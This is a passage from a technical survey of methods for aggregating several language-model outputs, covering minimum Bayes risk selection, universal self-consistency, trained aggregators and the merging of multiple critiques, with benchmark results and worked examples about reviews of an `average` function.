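With 256 samples, Embedding-Based Agreement was best in every row, but few users will collect that many judgments of one piece of work. With eight samples, it beat universal self-consistency in only two of the four rows for code and mathematics. An ordinary majority vote is better when there are final answers to count, and Llama reached 71.9% with one on mathematics.

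The experiment also tested whether the clusters are necessary. If every vector $\phi_i$ has length 1, a text's average cosine similarity to the sample is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \phi_i \cdot \phi_j = \phi_i \cdot \Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \phi_j\Bigr)$$

With cosine similarity as the utility, the MBR winner is therefore the text closest to the overall mean, and finding it takes $N$ comparisons instead of about $N^2$. On mathematics with Llama, this rule and the cluster-first method both reached 63.9% accuracy. With Qwen, it reached only 85.3%, against 89.9% with clusters. Clustering accounts for most of Qwen's gain over a random choice, although Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that it adds little. Choosing the text farthest from the mean lowered accuracy to 30% for Llama and 75% for Qwen, which is strong evidence that unusual answers tend to be wrong on these problems.

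### A judge as the utility

The utility can be a judge model's score instead of a similarity. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging. It read the request, a rubric, one candidate and a second candidate as the reference answer, then scored the first candidate from 1 to 5. For each of five Llama models, they sampled 30 candidates per request and selected the one with the highest average score.

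The main alternative was best-of-N, in which the same judge scores each candidate without a reference and selects the one with the highest score. The table shows the average change from each model's ordinary output on two sets of requests. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against GPT-4, and MT-Bench uses a scale from 1 to 10.

| Selection rule | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| MBR with the Prometheus judge | +3.62 points | +0.28 |
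| Best-of-N with the Prometheus judge | +1.74 points | +0.13 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 points | +0.08 |
| MBR with word overlap (ROUGE-1) | +1.33 points | +0.11 |
| MBR with sentence embeddings | −1.42 points | +0.03 |
| Longest candidate | −3.51 points | −0.04 |

MBR also beat best-of-N with five other judges. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, MBR raised the MT-Bench score by 0.41, while best-of-N raised it by 0.06. Wu and colleagues suggest that these judges are poor at scoring an answer without a reference, and that averaging many scores cancels some of their mistakes. The second explanation needs a fairer test, because MBR makes 870 comparisons for 30 candidates, while best-of-N uses only 30 scores. Having the best-of-N judge score each candidate 29 times would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

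Embeddings did badly here, although they worked well for Ontalvilla and colleagues. Wu and colleagues suspect that embeddings miss small differences between answers that mean nearly the same thing. Their candidates were probably very similar, because they sampled with little randomness. A judge can also give an evasive answer a low score even if the answer contradicts nothing, which might help prevent vague answers from being selected.

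Performance levelled off at around 20 candidates. To avoid running selection at every request, Wu and colleagues trained models on its results. Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters wrote 12 candidates for each of 3,000 prompts, and MBR identified the best and worst. The researchers then updated the models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text of a pair more probable relative to the worse one. After three rounds with new prompts, the smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval without selection was 8.9%, up from 5.2%, and the larger model's was 15.3%, up from 8.2%. Training on best-of-N selections gave 6.4% and 12.8%. Training on consensus could also reinforce any mistake that most of the candidates share.

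### Adding a reward model

A reward model scores a text on its own, so it can supply information that agreement lacks. But its scores are imperfect, and picking the highest of many scores tends to find texts that exploit its errors. Jinnai and colleagues saw best-of-N get worse beyond 32 candidates when the reward model had little training data. Their remedy adds the two signals:

$$\text{score}(y_i) = R(y_i) + \beta\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_j u(y_i, y_j)$$

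With $\beta = 0$ the combination is best-of-N, and with a very large $\beta$ it is MBR. On two sets of requests about helpfulness and harmlessness, it did better than either method alone. In the example with two camps, the vague review leads by 0.175 when each review's similarity to itself is left out of the average. With $\beta = 1$, a reward model would have to rate the definite reviews more than 0.175 higher than the vague one to change the result.

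Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues instead use the reward $R$ to weight each text's support for the others. The weight is proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, so a small $\beta$ gives nearly all the influence to the highest-scoring texts. With up to 256 samples on mathematics and programming problems, this method roughly matched or beat the better of best-of-N and reward-weighted voting, even when one of those two did much better than the other.

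This version can still select the vague review, even if the reward model gives that review no weight, because of its similarity to the other four. It would score 0.6, while each definite review would score 0.525, counting its perfect similarity to itself. A definite review wins only if its camp holds more than about 59% of the total weight.

### Answers that nobody wrote

The best answer may not be among the samples. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, 2026) convert each text into a structure that suits the task, such as a set of answers or a network of facts, and then calculate the best possible structure. They compare two sets by counting the items that appear in only one of them. The best set under this measure contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples.

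Suppose that three reviewers of `average` list these inputs as causing a crash:

| Reviewer | Empty list | List of strings | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | |
| 2 | | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | | Yes |

Each complaint is true and appears in two of the three reviews, so the best set contains all three complaints. That set differs from each review by one item. Any original review differs from each of the other two by two items, an average of 1.33 when its zero difference from itself is included. MBR selection could only have returned one of the original reviews, all of which are incomplete.

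Tomov and colleagues drew 20 samples from each of four models. On questions with several correct answers, the constructed sets had 0.53 to 0.86 errors per question, compared with 0.55 to 0.92 for the best selected sample. The F1 score improved by only 0.003 to 0.006, so much of the benefit was on the measure the method optimises. Summaries rebuilt from the constructed networks also scored 0.018 to 0.027 higher for faithfulness to the source, on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions with a single answer, the method is just a majority vote and has no advantage over selection.

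The risk of the best structure can serve as a disagreement score. If each answer is a probability distribution and KL divergence measures the differences, the best answer is the average distribution. Its risk is then the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also the between-evaluator term.

If no item appears in half of the samples, the best set is empty. Tomov and colleagues treat this as abstaining, which is sensible when each sample names a different ocean in answer to "Which oceans border the USA?" For critiques it can be a serious mistake, because if six reviewers each find a different real bug, the rule returns an empty list, which looks like approval. The threshold of one half assumes that missing a bug is as bad as reporting a false one. If missing a bug is $c$ times as bad, and a complaint's share of the reviews is taken as its probability of being true, the threshold becomes $1/(1+c)$.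 All six bugs are then listed if $c$ is more than 5.

### An experiment with written reviews

Most of these results come from answers, summaries and programs. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, worked with full reviews of scientific papers. They point out that it is often hard to define a utility for two texts, so their rule doesn't compare the reviews with each other. A judge model instead rates each review against every score $\omega$ that the paper might deserve, and the rule selects

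$$\arg\max_y \sum_{\omega} p(\omega \mid x)\, u(y, \omega)$$

The judge's rating covers both the review's quality and its fit with the score. With 64 reviews per paper, the selected reviews were more actionable than a random one. On conference papers, a separate model's rating rose from 1.92 to 2.26 out of 4 for Mistral, and by 0.14 and 0.10 for two other models. But the predicted scores were right only about a third of the time, and replacing them with better ones based on human reviews made no significant difference. The gain probably came mainly from the judge recognising good reviews, not from the uncertainty about the score.

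A more cautious rule, which maximises utility in the worst plausible case, had a problem similar to the selection of vague texts. In a tutoring experiment, it favoured replies that were generic or gave away the solution, and its average reward was lower than that of a randomly chosen reply (0.81 against 0.86).

### When the central text is likely to be right

A simple model helps to show when centrality indicates quality. Suppose that a share $p$ of a large sample is right. Let $a$ be the similarity between two right texts, $b$ the similarity between two wrong ones, and $c$ the similarity between a right and a wrong one. A right text has an average similarity of $pa + (1-p)c$, and a wrong one has $pc + (1-p)b$, so the right texts win if

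$$p(a - c) > (1-p)(b - c)$$

| Situation | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Share that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right texts agree, wrong ones scatter | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | More than 11% |
| Right texts agree, wrong ones repeat one error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 50% |
| Right texts differ, wrong ones repeat one error | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | More than 80% |

Mathematics problems are often like the first row, because they have one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. Open-ended critiques can easily be like the last row. Several evaluators may each find a different bug while others repeat the same false complaint about truncated division, so a review making that complaint becomes the most central.

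The sample also has to contain enough correct texts. If a model makes a consistent error, drawing more samples from it won't provide them, but pooling samples from different models may. When Daheim and colleagues applied MBR to translations from one, two and three models, the BLEU scores were 24.6, 26.7 and 29.1. The number of candidates also grew from 10 to 30, which may explain part of the improvement, but in separate tests the gains were larger when the combined models produced more varied outputs.

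Finally, the utility has to distinguish right judgments from wrong ones. With the sentence encoder that gave contradictory answers a mean similarity of 0.91, $c$ is nearly as large as $a$, so differences in length or style can decide which judgment is selected. Even a good utility has flaws, and selection can favor texts that score well because of them. Daheim and Gurevych warn about this "metric bias", and *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) addresses overfitting in MBR. It is therefore safer to check the selected judgments with a different measure from the one used to select them.

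## Asking a language model to find the consensus

MBR selection needs a utility for every pair of texts, and a poor one can select a vague or wrong text. Universal self-consistency (USC), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no utility, because a language model makes the choice:

1. Sample several responses to the same question, typically eight.
2. Number them and put them in one prompt after the question.
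3. Tell the model to "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus" and to start its reply with that response's number.
4. Return the chosen response unchanged.

The model's reply is short, so most of the extra time and memory goes to reading the candidates. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, measured 7% to 18% more time and 8% to 20% more memory than generating ten candidates alone.

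For the five reviews of `average`, the model should pick A, B or C. The prompt doesn't specify which of the three is best, or whether C's recommendation counts as the same point as A's crash report. The model has to decide both, and a reader can't tell from its reply what it decided.

### The 2023 results

Chen and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Each model wrote eight candidates and then chose among its own. The table gives the percentage of correct or truthful answers for PaLM 2-L. In the last column, a question counts as solved if any of the eight candidates was good enough.

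| Task | One answer, no randomness | USC | Ordinary vote | Any of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 85.7 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 96.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 57.2 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 62.1 | 67.7 | n/a | 93.8 |

USC nearly matched the vote on mathematics without a program to extract the answers. On database queries, gpt-3.5-turbo reached 45.5% with USC, without running the queries, and 45.6% with voting on their outputs. TruthfulQA is closest to written judgments because its answers are open text that an ordinary vote can't count. USC helped there, but it still missed a truthful candidate on about a quarter of the questions.

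Shuffling the candidates into five random orders hardly changed the averages. Accuracy on GSM8K was 89.7% and truthfulness was 68.3%, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6 points. Many individual choices can change without changing the average, so a user with one set of reviews might still get a different result from a different order.

The wording of the request mattered more, and changed what the model selected even from similar candidates. Asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1) from 40.2 to 42.4 on government reports and from 31.7 to 33.0 on television transcripts. With critiques, the same request would risk selecting more invented problems.

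### Whether consistency is easier to judge than correctness

The method assumes that a model can compare answers with each other more easily than it can tell which is right. This is plausible, since someone who knows no Python can see that A and B both mention an input of length zero. As evidence, Chen and colleagues report that on mathematics, USC chose the same answer as the ordinary vote more often than either method was correct.

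This is weak evidence, because a random choice can also agree with the majority more often than it is correct. In Oh and Lee's experiments on MATH with Llama 3.1-8B, a random response belonged to the majority 64% of the time, although a single response was correct only 39% of the time. Averaging their results over three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters gives these rates of choosing a majority response from ten:

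| Selector | Short answers | Longer answers and code |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 85% | 76% |
| USC | 88% | 80% |
| Trained embeddings | 98% | 92% |

USC was only three or four points better than chance. Oh and Lee's own method, the trained embeddings, adds six trained tokens to the end of each response and compares the model's internal vectors at those tokens. GPT-4.1 identified the majority among the longer answers, so some apparent mistakes may be disagreements about which answers match. The 70-billion-parameter model was better at the task than the smallest one, reaching 91% on MATH against 84% for a random choice, and current models may be better still.

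USC can also be more accurate than the embeddings even when it finds the majority less often. With the largest model on TruthfulQA, it chose a truthful answer 50.6% of the time, against 48.8% for the embeddings. Oh and Lee attribute such cases to the model reasoning about the answers. It may choose the response its reasoning favors, despite an instruction to follow the majority.

That may be welcome if the model is right, but a reply of "Response 3" doesn't show whether the model chose it by counting, by reasoning or for its style. With a similarity matrix, someone can check which texts matched. An ordinary vote also gives the winner's share as a measure of confidence, but USC provides no such measure, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One remedy would be to have the model list the groups of matching reviews and have a program count the reviews in each group. A person could then check the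 groups.

### More candidates can make the choice worse

USC's accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of candidates increased from eight to 16. Its performance on television transcripts stopped improving after five candidates, but it continued to improve with more candidates on TruthfulQA and database queries. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model read long prompts poorly and made counting errors.

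Later tests found the same problem with more candidates. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, compared 8 and 64 candidates from Llama 3.1-8B:

| Task | USC, 8 | USC, 64 | Vote, 8 | Vote, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 87.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 43.8 | 41.3 | 47.6 | 50.4 |

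They omitted some results for USC because the candidates for over 20% of the questions didn't fit in the model's context. Ontalvilla and colleagues also saw USC get worse as they added candidates. Newer models can fit much longer prompts, but they may still have trouble with the counting. Neither limit is likely to matter much for a panel of five or ten short reviews.

### Training a model to write the final answer

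An aggregator doesn't have to return one of the candidates. In general, it is a distribution $\pi$ over final texts $\tilde{y}$, given a question $x$ and candidates $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$\tilde{y} \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_m)$$

*SPIRAL* (2026) describes self-consistency as a special case in which $\pi$ allows only candidates with the most common answer. USC allows any candidate and has a model choose among them. A model that writes its own answer can return any text, including text that ignores the candidates.

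In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B to combine several candidate solutions into one, and called the resulting model AggLM. They prompted it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas, and told it that any, all or none of the candidates may be correct. The training data came from about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Qwen3-1.7B generated 128 solutions to each problem, which the researchers divided into 16 sets of eight.

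They then used reinforcement learning. For each set, the model wrote eight final solutions, and each received a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Training made the solutions that scored above the average of the eight more probable. If all eight failed, none was above average, and the model learned nothing from that set.

The mix of sets used for training therefore mattered. Zhao and colleagues called a set "hard" if its most common answer was wrong. On AIME 2025, a competition for high-school students, training only on hard sets gave 46.1% accuracy, barely above the 44.9% without training. Adding half as many easy sets as hard ones gave 50.0%, but adding all the easy sets, 2.7 times as many as the hard ones, gave 46.7%. With too many easy sets, a model can earn most of its reward by following the majority.

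The table gives the accuracy with eight candidates on AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Same model, prompted but not trained | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Any of the eight correct | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

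AggLM beat the vote by 3 to 5 points, and by 1 to 8 points on solutions from a stronger 8-billion-parameter model. Training the solver on the same problems changed its single-solution accuracy by −1 to +5 points, so extra training in mathematics doesn't explain AggLM's advantage. Each competition has only 30 problems, although averaging over 16 sets per problem makes the results less noisy.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains one model both to write candidate answers and to combine them into a final answer. It rewards a group of candidates if any of them is correct, which encourages variety, and rewards the final answer only if it is correct. Both rewards require a known answer. An evaluator's verdict can sometimes supply one, but training a model to combine critiques would require a record of the real flaws.

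### How often a correct minority wins

AggLM beat voting by the widest margin when the most common answer had few votes, and roughly tied with it when the majority was large. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often AggLM recovers a correct minority answer.

In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one that had read four of the smaller model's attempts and written an improved solution. When exactly one of the four attempts was correct, the trained model was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for voting. When none was correct, it was right 5.9% of the time.

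Untrained judges can do much worse. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked at GSM8K problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right. A model acting as a judge recovered the right answer in 6.7% of these cases, and a model solving the problem again did so in 34.7%. A method that examines the points where the candidates' reasoning diverges reached 65.4%. The judge was right in 89.6% of cases where the majority was right, so it probably followed the majority most of the time.

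A judge that can overrule the majority will sometimes reject a correct answer. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compared a judge's first choice with voting. Where correct candidates were in the minority, the judge did better on 54.5% of questions and worse on 24.5%. Where most candidates were correct, it did better on 8.7% and worse on 17.6%. The better method therefore depends on how often the majority is right, which users usually don't know.

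### Finding the consensus or solving the problem again

A correct final answer doesn't show how the aggregator reached it. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, found that their trained aggregator mostly copied one of the candidates' answers. On MATH it was right 79.2% of the time, and in 75.6% of all cases it had repeated a correct candidate's answer. Most of the correct answers that seemed new came from candidates whose answers the program had failed to extract.

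*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) added a useful control in which the same model solves the problem again without seeing the candidates. The experiment used an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, 60 competition problems and sets of four candidates.

| Correct candidates | Reads candidates, then answers | Solves again without them | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
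| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, the aggregator got 15.5% right, less than it would have without the candidates. This result is therefore not good evidence that it can combine partial ideas. It wrote about 1,700 tokens on these sets, compared with 8,300 for a fresh solution, so the candidates may have led it to do less work. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, which suggests that the long prompt was a distraction too. When one candidate was correct, the aggregator's advantage over a fresh solution was not statistically significant. Neither was voting's lead over the aggregator when two or more were correct.

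Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested whether aggregators count final answers. They took sets in which most candidates were correct, swapped the correct and incorrect final answers, and left the reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell by up to 52 points for a prompted aggregator and by up to 64 for one trained with Zhao and colleagues' method. An aggregator that relied on the reasoning should have lost much less, so both seem to have relied largely on counting votes. Wu, Chen and colleagues' own method, which briefly trains a small set of added weights on the candidates before answering, lost 5 to 17 points. But when all eight candidates were wrong, it was about five points less accurate than the same model thinking at length without the candidates.

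Suppose a model reads the five reviews together with the code and reports that `average` fails on an empty list. It may have picked out the most common complaint, or it may have found the flaw itself by reading the code. In the second case, its report is a sixth opinion and doesn't show what the five reviewers agreed on. If all five had made E's false complaint about truncation, a faithful report of the consensus would repeat it, while a model that reviewed the code again might correct it.

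Someone who wants the consensus can withhold the code, though the model then can't check any of the claims. If they want the best judgment instead, they should provide the code and run Farmanfarmaian's control, which is to ask the same model for a review without showing it the other reviews.

Making the model choose a candidate by number stops it from returning a new answer, although it may still solve the problem itself before choosing. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) adopts this rule because models that could write freely tended to solve the problem again and return new, often wrong, answers. The rule suits open-ended work less well. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), selecting one result did much worse than writing a new one on research tasks, where each candidate had different strengths. The difference was smaller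 on search tasks, where candidates tended to be clearly right or wrong. Critiques that each find a different real bug are more like the research tasks.

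## Merging several critiques into one

A merged critique can keep the different bugs that several evaluators find, but someone has to decide which of their complaints belong in it.

Whole reviews are too coarse for that decision. F, the sixth reviewer of `average` mentioned earlier, was right about the empty list but wrong about truncation, so a rule that accepts or rejects whole reviews must either accept a false complaint or lose a vote for a true one. Suppose a seventh reviewer, G, writes, "A generator has no length, so passing one raises a TypeError." (A generator is a Python object that produces its values one at a time.) Split into critique points, the seven reviews contain only three distinct complaints, and D makes none of them.

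| Complaint | Reviewers | Result of a test |
|---|---|---|
| An empty list causes an error | A, B, C, F | `average([])` raises a ZeroDivisionError |
| The division truncates | E, F | `average([1, 2])` returns 1.5 |
| A generator causes an error | G | `average(x for x in [1, 2])` raises a TypeError |

Requiring two mentions would keep the false complaint about truncation and drop G's true one, whereas testing each complaint would avoid both errors.

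### From reviews to a merged list

A merging system has to split the reviews into points, match the points across reviews, check them, decide which to keep, and write the result.

Gusev defines a point as one problem that needs one fix, and leaves out praise and neutral remarks. A model read each review and returned a verbatim quote, a one-sentence paraphrase and a category for each point. Gusev tested this method on 218 reviews that other researchers had already split into 1,930 items, and 96.7% of these items contained at least one of the model's quotes.

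Some systems split critiques more finely. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces MetaCritique, which grades critiques by splitting them into "atomic information units", the smallest pieces that make sense on their own. B's review is one critique point, but it might contain three such units: the missing guard, the error and the error's type. Small units are easier to check, but they give a wordy complaint more weight than a brief one.

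Matching critiques requires one of the equivalence tests described earlier, usually after a filter that takes little compute has reduced the number of pairs. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges reasoning steps instead of critiques, clustering by cosine similarity removed 83% of the pairs before a model compared the rest. The model would have accepted only 1.7% of the removed pairs as matches, but these may be a large share of all true matches, because true matches are rare among all possible pairs. A missed match splits one well-supported complaint into several that each appear isolated, and a false match counts votes for one complaint toward a different one.

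The best check is a test like the ones in the table. Where no test exists, a model can judge each point separately. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 judged whether each unit of a critique was factual and agreed with the human labels on 88% to 89% of units. A person who had not helped with the labelling agreed on 86% to 90%. The critiques were about question answering, reasoning, entailment and summaries. The experiment left out tasks where finding errors requires special tools, such as code generation, so a check by reading alone may do worse on code.

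### How many critics should have to agree

Suppose that $n$ critics work independently and each raises a given point with probability $p$. The probability that at least $k$ of them raise it is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

The table assumes that five critics each find any given real flaw with probability 0.4 and raise any given false point with probability 0.05. The last column is the expected number of real flaws on the list divided by the expected total number of points, assuming that the work has six real flaws and that there are 20 false points a critic might plausibly raise.

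| Rule | Real flaws kept | False points kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, no merging | 40% | 5% | 71% |
| At least one mention | 92% | 23% | 55% |
| At least two mentions | 66% | 2.3% | 90% |
| At least three mentions | 32% | 0.1% | 99% |

Keeping only the flaws that at least three of five critics mention finds fewer real flaws than a single critic does. Most critics here miss any particular flaw, so a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

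Majority voting suits verdicts better than lists of flaws because every judge has to give a verdict, but reviewers don't comment on every possible flaw. If five independent judges each have a 60% chance of giving the right verdict, their majority is right 68% of the time. With lists of flaws, a reviewer who never mentions generators hasn't claimed that the function accepts them, so counting that reviewer against G's complaint treats an oversight as a denial.

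Even requiring two mentions of a problem can be too strict. In 2027, three reviews of an ICLR submission together raised an average of 19.0 distinct problems, and a third review added 5.46 that the other two had missed. Gusev's figures imply that about 86% of the distinct problems appeared in only one of the three reviews. Many of these may be trivial or wrong, but a two-mention rule would discard them all without checking.

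With the numbers above, five critics produce on average 1.6 real points and 4.1 false ones that only one critic mentions, so a point with a single mention has a 28% chance of being real. By the earlier threshold of $1/(1+c)$, such a point is worth keeping if missing a real flaw is more than about 2.6 times as bad as reporting a false one. Missing a flaw is probably that much worse in a security review, but probably not in comments on a student's first essay.

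Checking each point can work better than counting how many critics mention it. Suppose the system keeps every point that at least one critic mentions, then applies a check that passes 90% of real flaws and 20% of false points. It keeps 83% of the real flaws, with a precision of 85%. Requiring two mentions keeps only 66% of the real flaws, with a precision of 90%. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the critics', which is optimistic if the same model does both jobs.

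Experiments with fixed labels show the same trade-off. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used three inexpensive models to grade 1,000 proofs as pass or fail. Requiring all three models to pass a proof, instead of two, raised precision from 0.744 to 0.855 and lowered recall from 0.912 to 0.777. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared agreement thresholds from 30% to 80%. Higher thresholds generally helped models confirm that a patch had fixed a security hole, but slightly reduced their accuracy at finding holes.

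### Critics that miss the same flaws

Real critics aren't independent. As a simple model, suppose that for half of all points, either all five critics raise the point or none does, and that for the other half they remain independent.

| Rule | Real flaws kept: independent | Half shared | False points kept: independent | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mention | 92% | 66% | 23% | 14% |
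| At least two mentions | 66% | 53% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| At least three mentions | 32% | 36% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Keeping every point now finds fewer flaws, because extra critics often repeat the first one. The stricter rules also protect much less against false points, which are about 22 times as likely as before to get three mentions.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, provide data for a rough estimate of how much combining reviews helps. They planted errors in scientific papers and had six models review them with the same software. Each model caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors, and together they caught 83.3%. If their misses had been independent, the six would have caught more than 99%. Adding the other five models to the best one was therefore worthwhile, but all six missed about one error in six.

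The 83.3% measures only recall, and it comes with a long list of comments to read. On conference papers, the best model wrote about 19 comments per paper, and all six together wrote about 77 before any merging. Nguyen and colleagues also put the software online with a final step that merges duplicate comments. Users liked 1.44 times as many comments as they disliked, and their most common complaints were about false positives and nitpicks.

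Combining labels also helps less when the critics are similar. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), models decided which studies to include in a literature review. They agreed with each other far more often than their accuracy would explain, so there was little to gain from combining them.

### MultiCritique

Lan, Zhang and colleagues built MultiCritique, an early system that carried out all of these steps, to produce training data (*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, 2024). Its four critics were GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B, all since superseded. Each one reviewed 32,100 responses to questions and requests. Every critique point included the sentence at fault, a description of the flaw, the criterion it violated, its severity and a suggested revision.

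GPT-4 then read all four critiques together and put each point in one of seven classes. Human annotators had given each class a penalty.

| Class of critique point | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Accurate and helpful | 0 |
| Wrong severity | 1 |
| Reasonable suggestion that wouldn't improve the response | 1 |
| Wrong criterion | 2 |
| Inaccurate description of the flaw | 4 |
| Suggestion that is unreasonable or adds an error | 4 |
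| No flaw in the cited sentence | 5 |

The classes are more useful for merging than a plain "true" or "false" because they separate points an editor can repair from points the editor has to delete, such as a complaint about a sound sentence. If a point describes a real flaw but exaggerates its severity, the editor only needs to change one word.

Finally, GPT-4 wrote the merged critique, with instructions to keep every helpful point, combine points about the same sentence, and drop flawed points, or repair them if no other point covered the same problem. No rule required a second critic to agree, so GPT-4 could keep an objection that only one critic raised if it judged the objection accurate.

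The four critics did not see each other's work. In a preliminary study, Lan and colleagues had found that models were easily swayed by other models' critiques. They worried that the four critiques would end up reflecting the opinions of only one or two models, and that one model's mistake would spread to the rest. Discussion between the models would also have cost more and taken longer. Their concern fits the calculation above, since sharing drafts makes critics less independent. However, the design has a weakness in that GPT-4 was both one of the four critics and the only judge of all their points.

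Lan and colleagues tested the merging by training a small model on the merged critiques and comparing it with copies trained on critiques from a single critic. GPT-4 then rated the critiques that each model wrote. The model trained on merged critiques scored 5.17 out of 10, the copy trained on GPT-4's critiques scored 5.07, and the other copies scored between 4.84 and 5.01. Merging therefore improved on the best single critic by only 0.10, and that critic, GPT-4, was also the judge.

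For a second stage of training, the researchers needed pairs of a better and a worse critique of the same response. They added up each critique's penalties and paired critiques whose totals differed by more than 5. The merged critique automatically received a total of 0, as if it had no flaws. To filter the pairs, they had four other models each revise the response eight times with each critique, and kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. This filter mattered more than the merging. The second stage raised the rating of the model's critiques from 5.71 to 6.07 with the filter, but lowered it to 4.84 without it.

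### Ten reviews of one pull request

The most direct evidence on merging written critiques comes from code review. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) from popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for changes in half of them, with an average of 1.9 changes each. The other half needed no changes, so any comment on them counted as false.

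The Multi-Review method runs a reviewing tool several times on the same pull request, then gives all the reviews to a model and asks it for a single better one. The model does the splitting, matching and checking within that one request. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both wrote and merged the reviews. The precision for ten reviews is calculated from the other two figures.

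| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 16.9% | 13.9% | 15.25% |
| Ten reviews, merged | 17.1% | 30.4% | 21.91% |

Recall rose by 118.83% and F1 by 43.67%, while precision barely changed. About five in six comments still matched nothing that the human reviewers had asked for. The merging model reduced about eight comments per pull request, the total across ten reviews, to fewer than two. But it wasn't much better at recognising real issues than the model that wrote the reviews, which is unsurprising since they were the same model.

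Merging the first five reviews gave most of the benefit, with an F1 of 20.48%. This was better than the 19.38% from one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost about a third less. But a better critic can find more issues without merging. GPT-5 found 35.9% of the issues in a single review, more than the ten merged reviews did.

If the ten reviews had been independent, each with a 13.9% chance of finding any given issue, together they would have contained 78% of the issues. The merged review had 30%. Some of the shortfall comes from issues that every run missed, and some from real issues that the merging model discarded. Zeng and colleagues stress how unstable the reviews were, since only 27 of roughly 950 issues appeared in all five runs of one model. Yet if the runs were independent and every issue were equally easy to find, even GPT-5, the model with the highest recall, would find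 only about six issues in all five runs. A few issues seem easy to find, and whether a review catches one of the others depends partly on luck.

Zeng and colleagues also read 100 of the false comments about how the code behaves. In 48% of them, the model had failed to account for the surrounding code. One comment warned that an operation would fail unless a variable was a tuple, although the same set of changes had made it a tuple. Another 16% were too vague to act on. Ten runs that miss the same context can all raise the same false alarm, so a stricter counting rule might not remove it. Giving the merging model the relevant code seems more promising.

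More reviewing doesn't always help. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review pass had lower precision than a single pass (21.0% versus 26.2%) and lower recall.

### Scoring a merged critique

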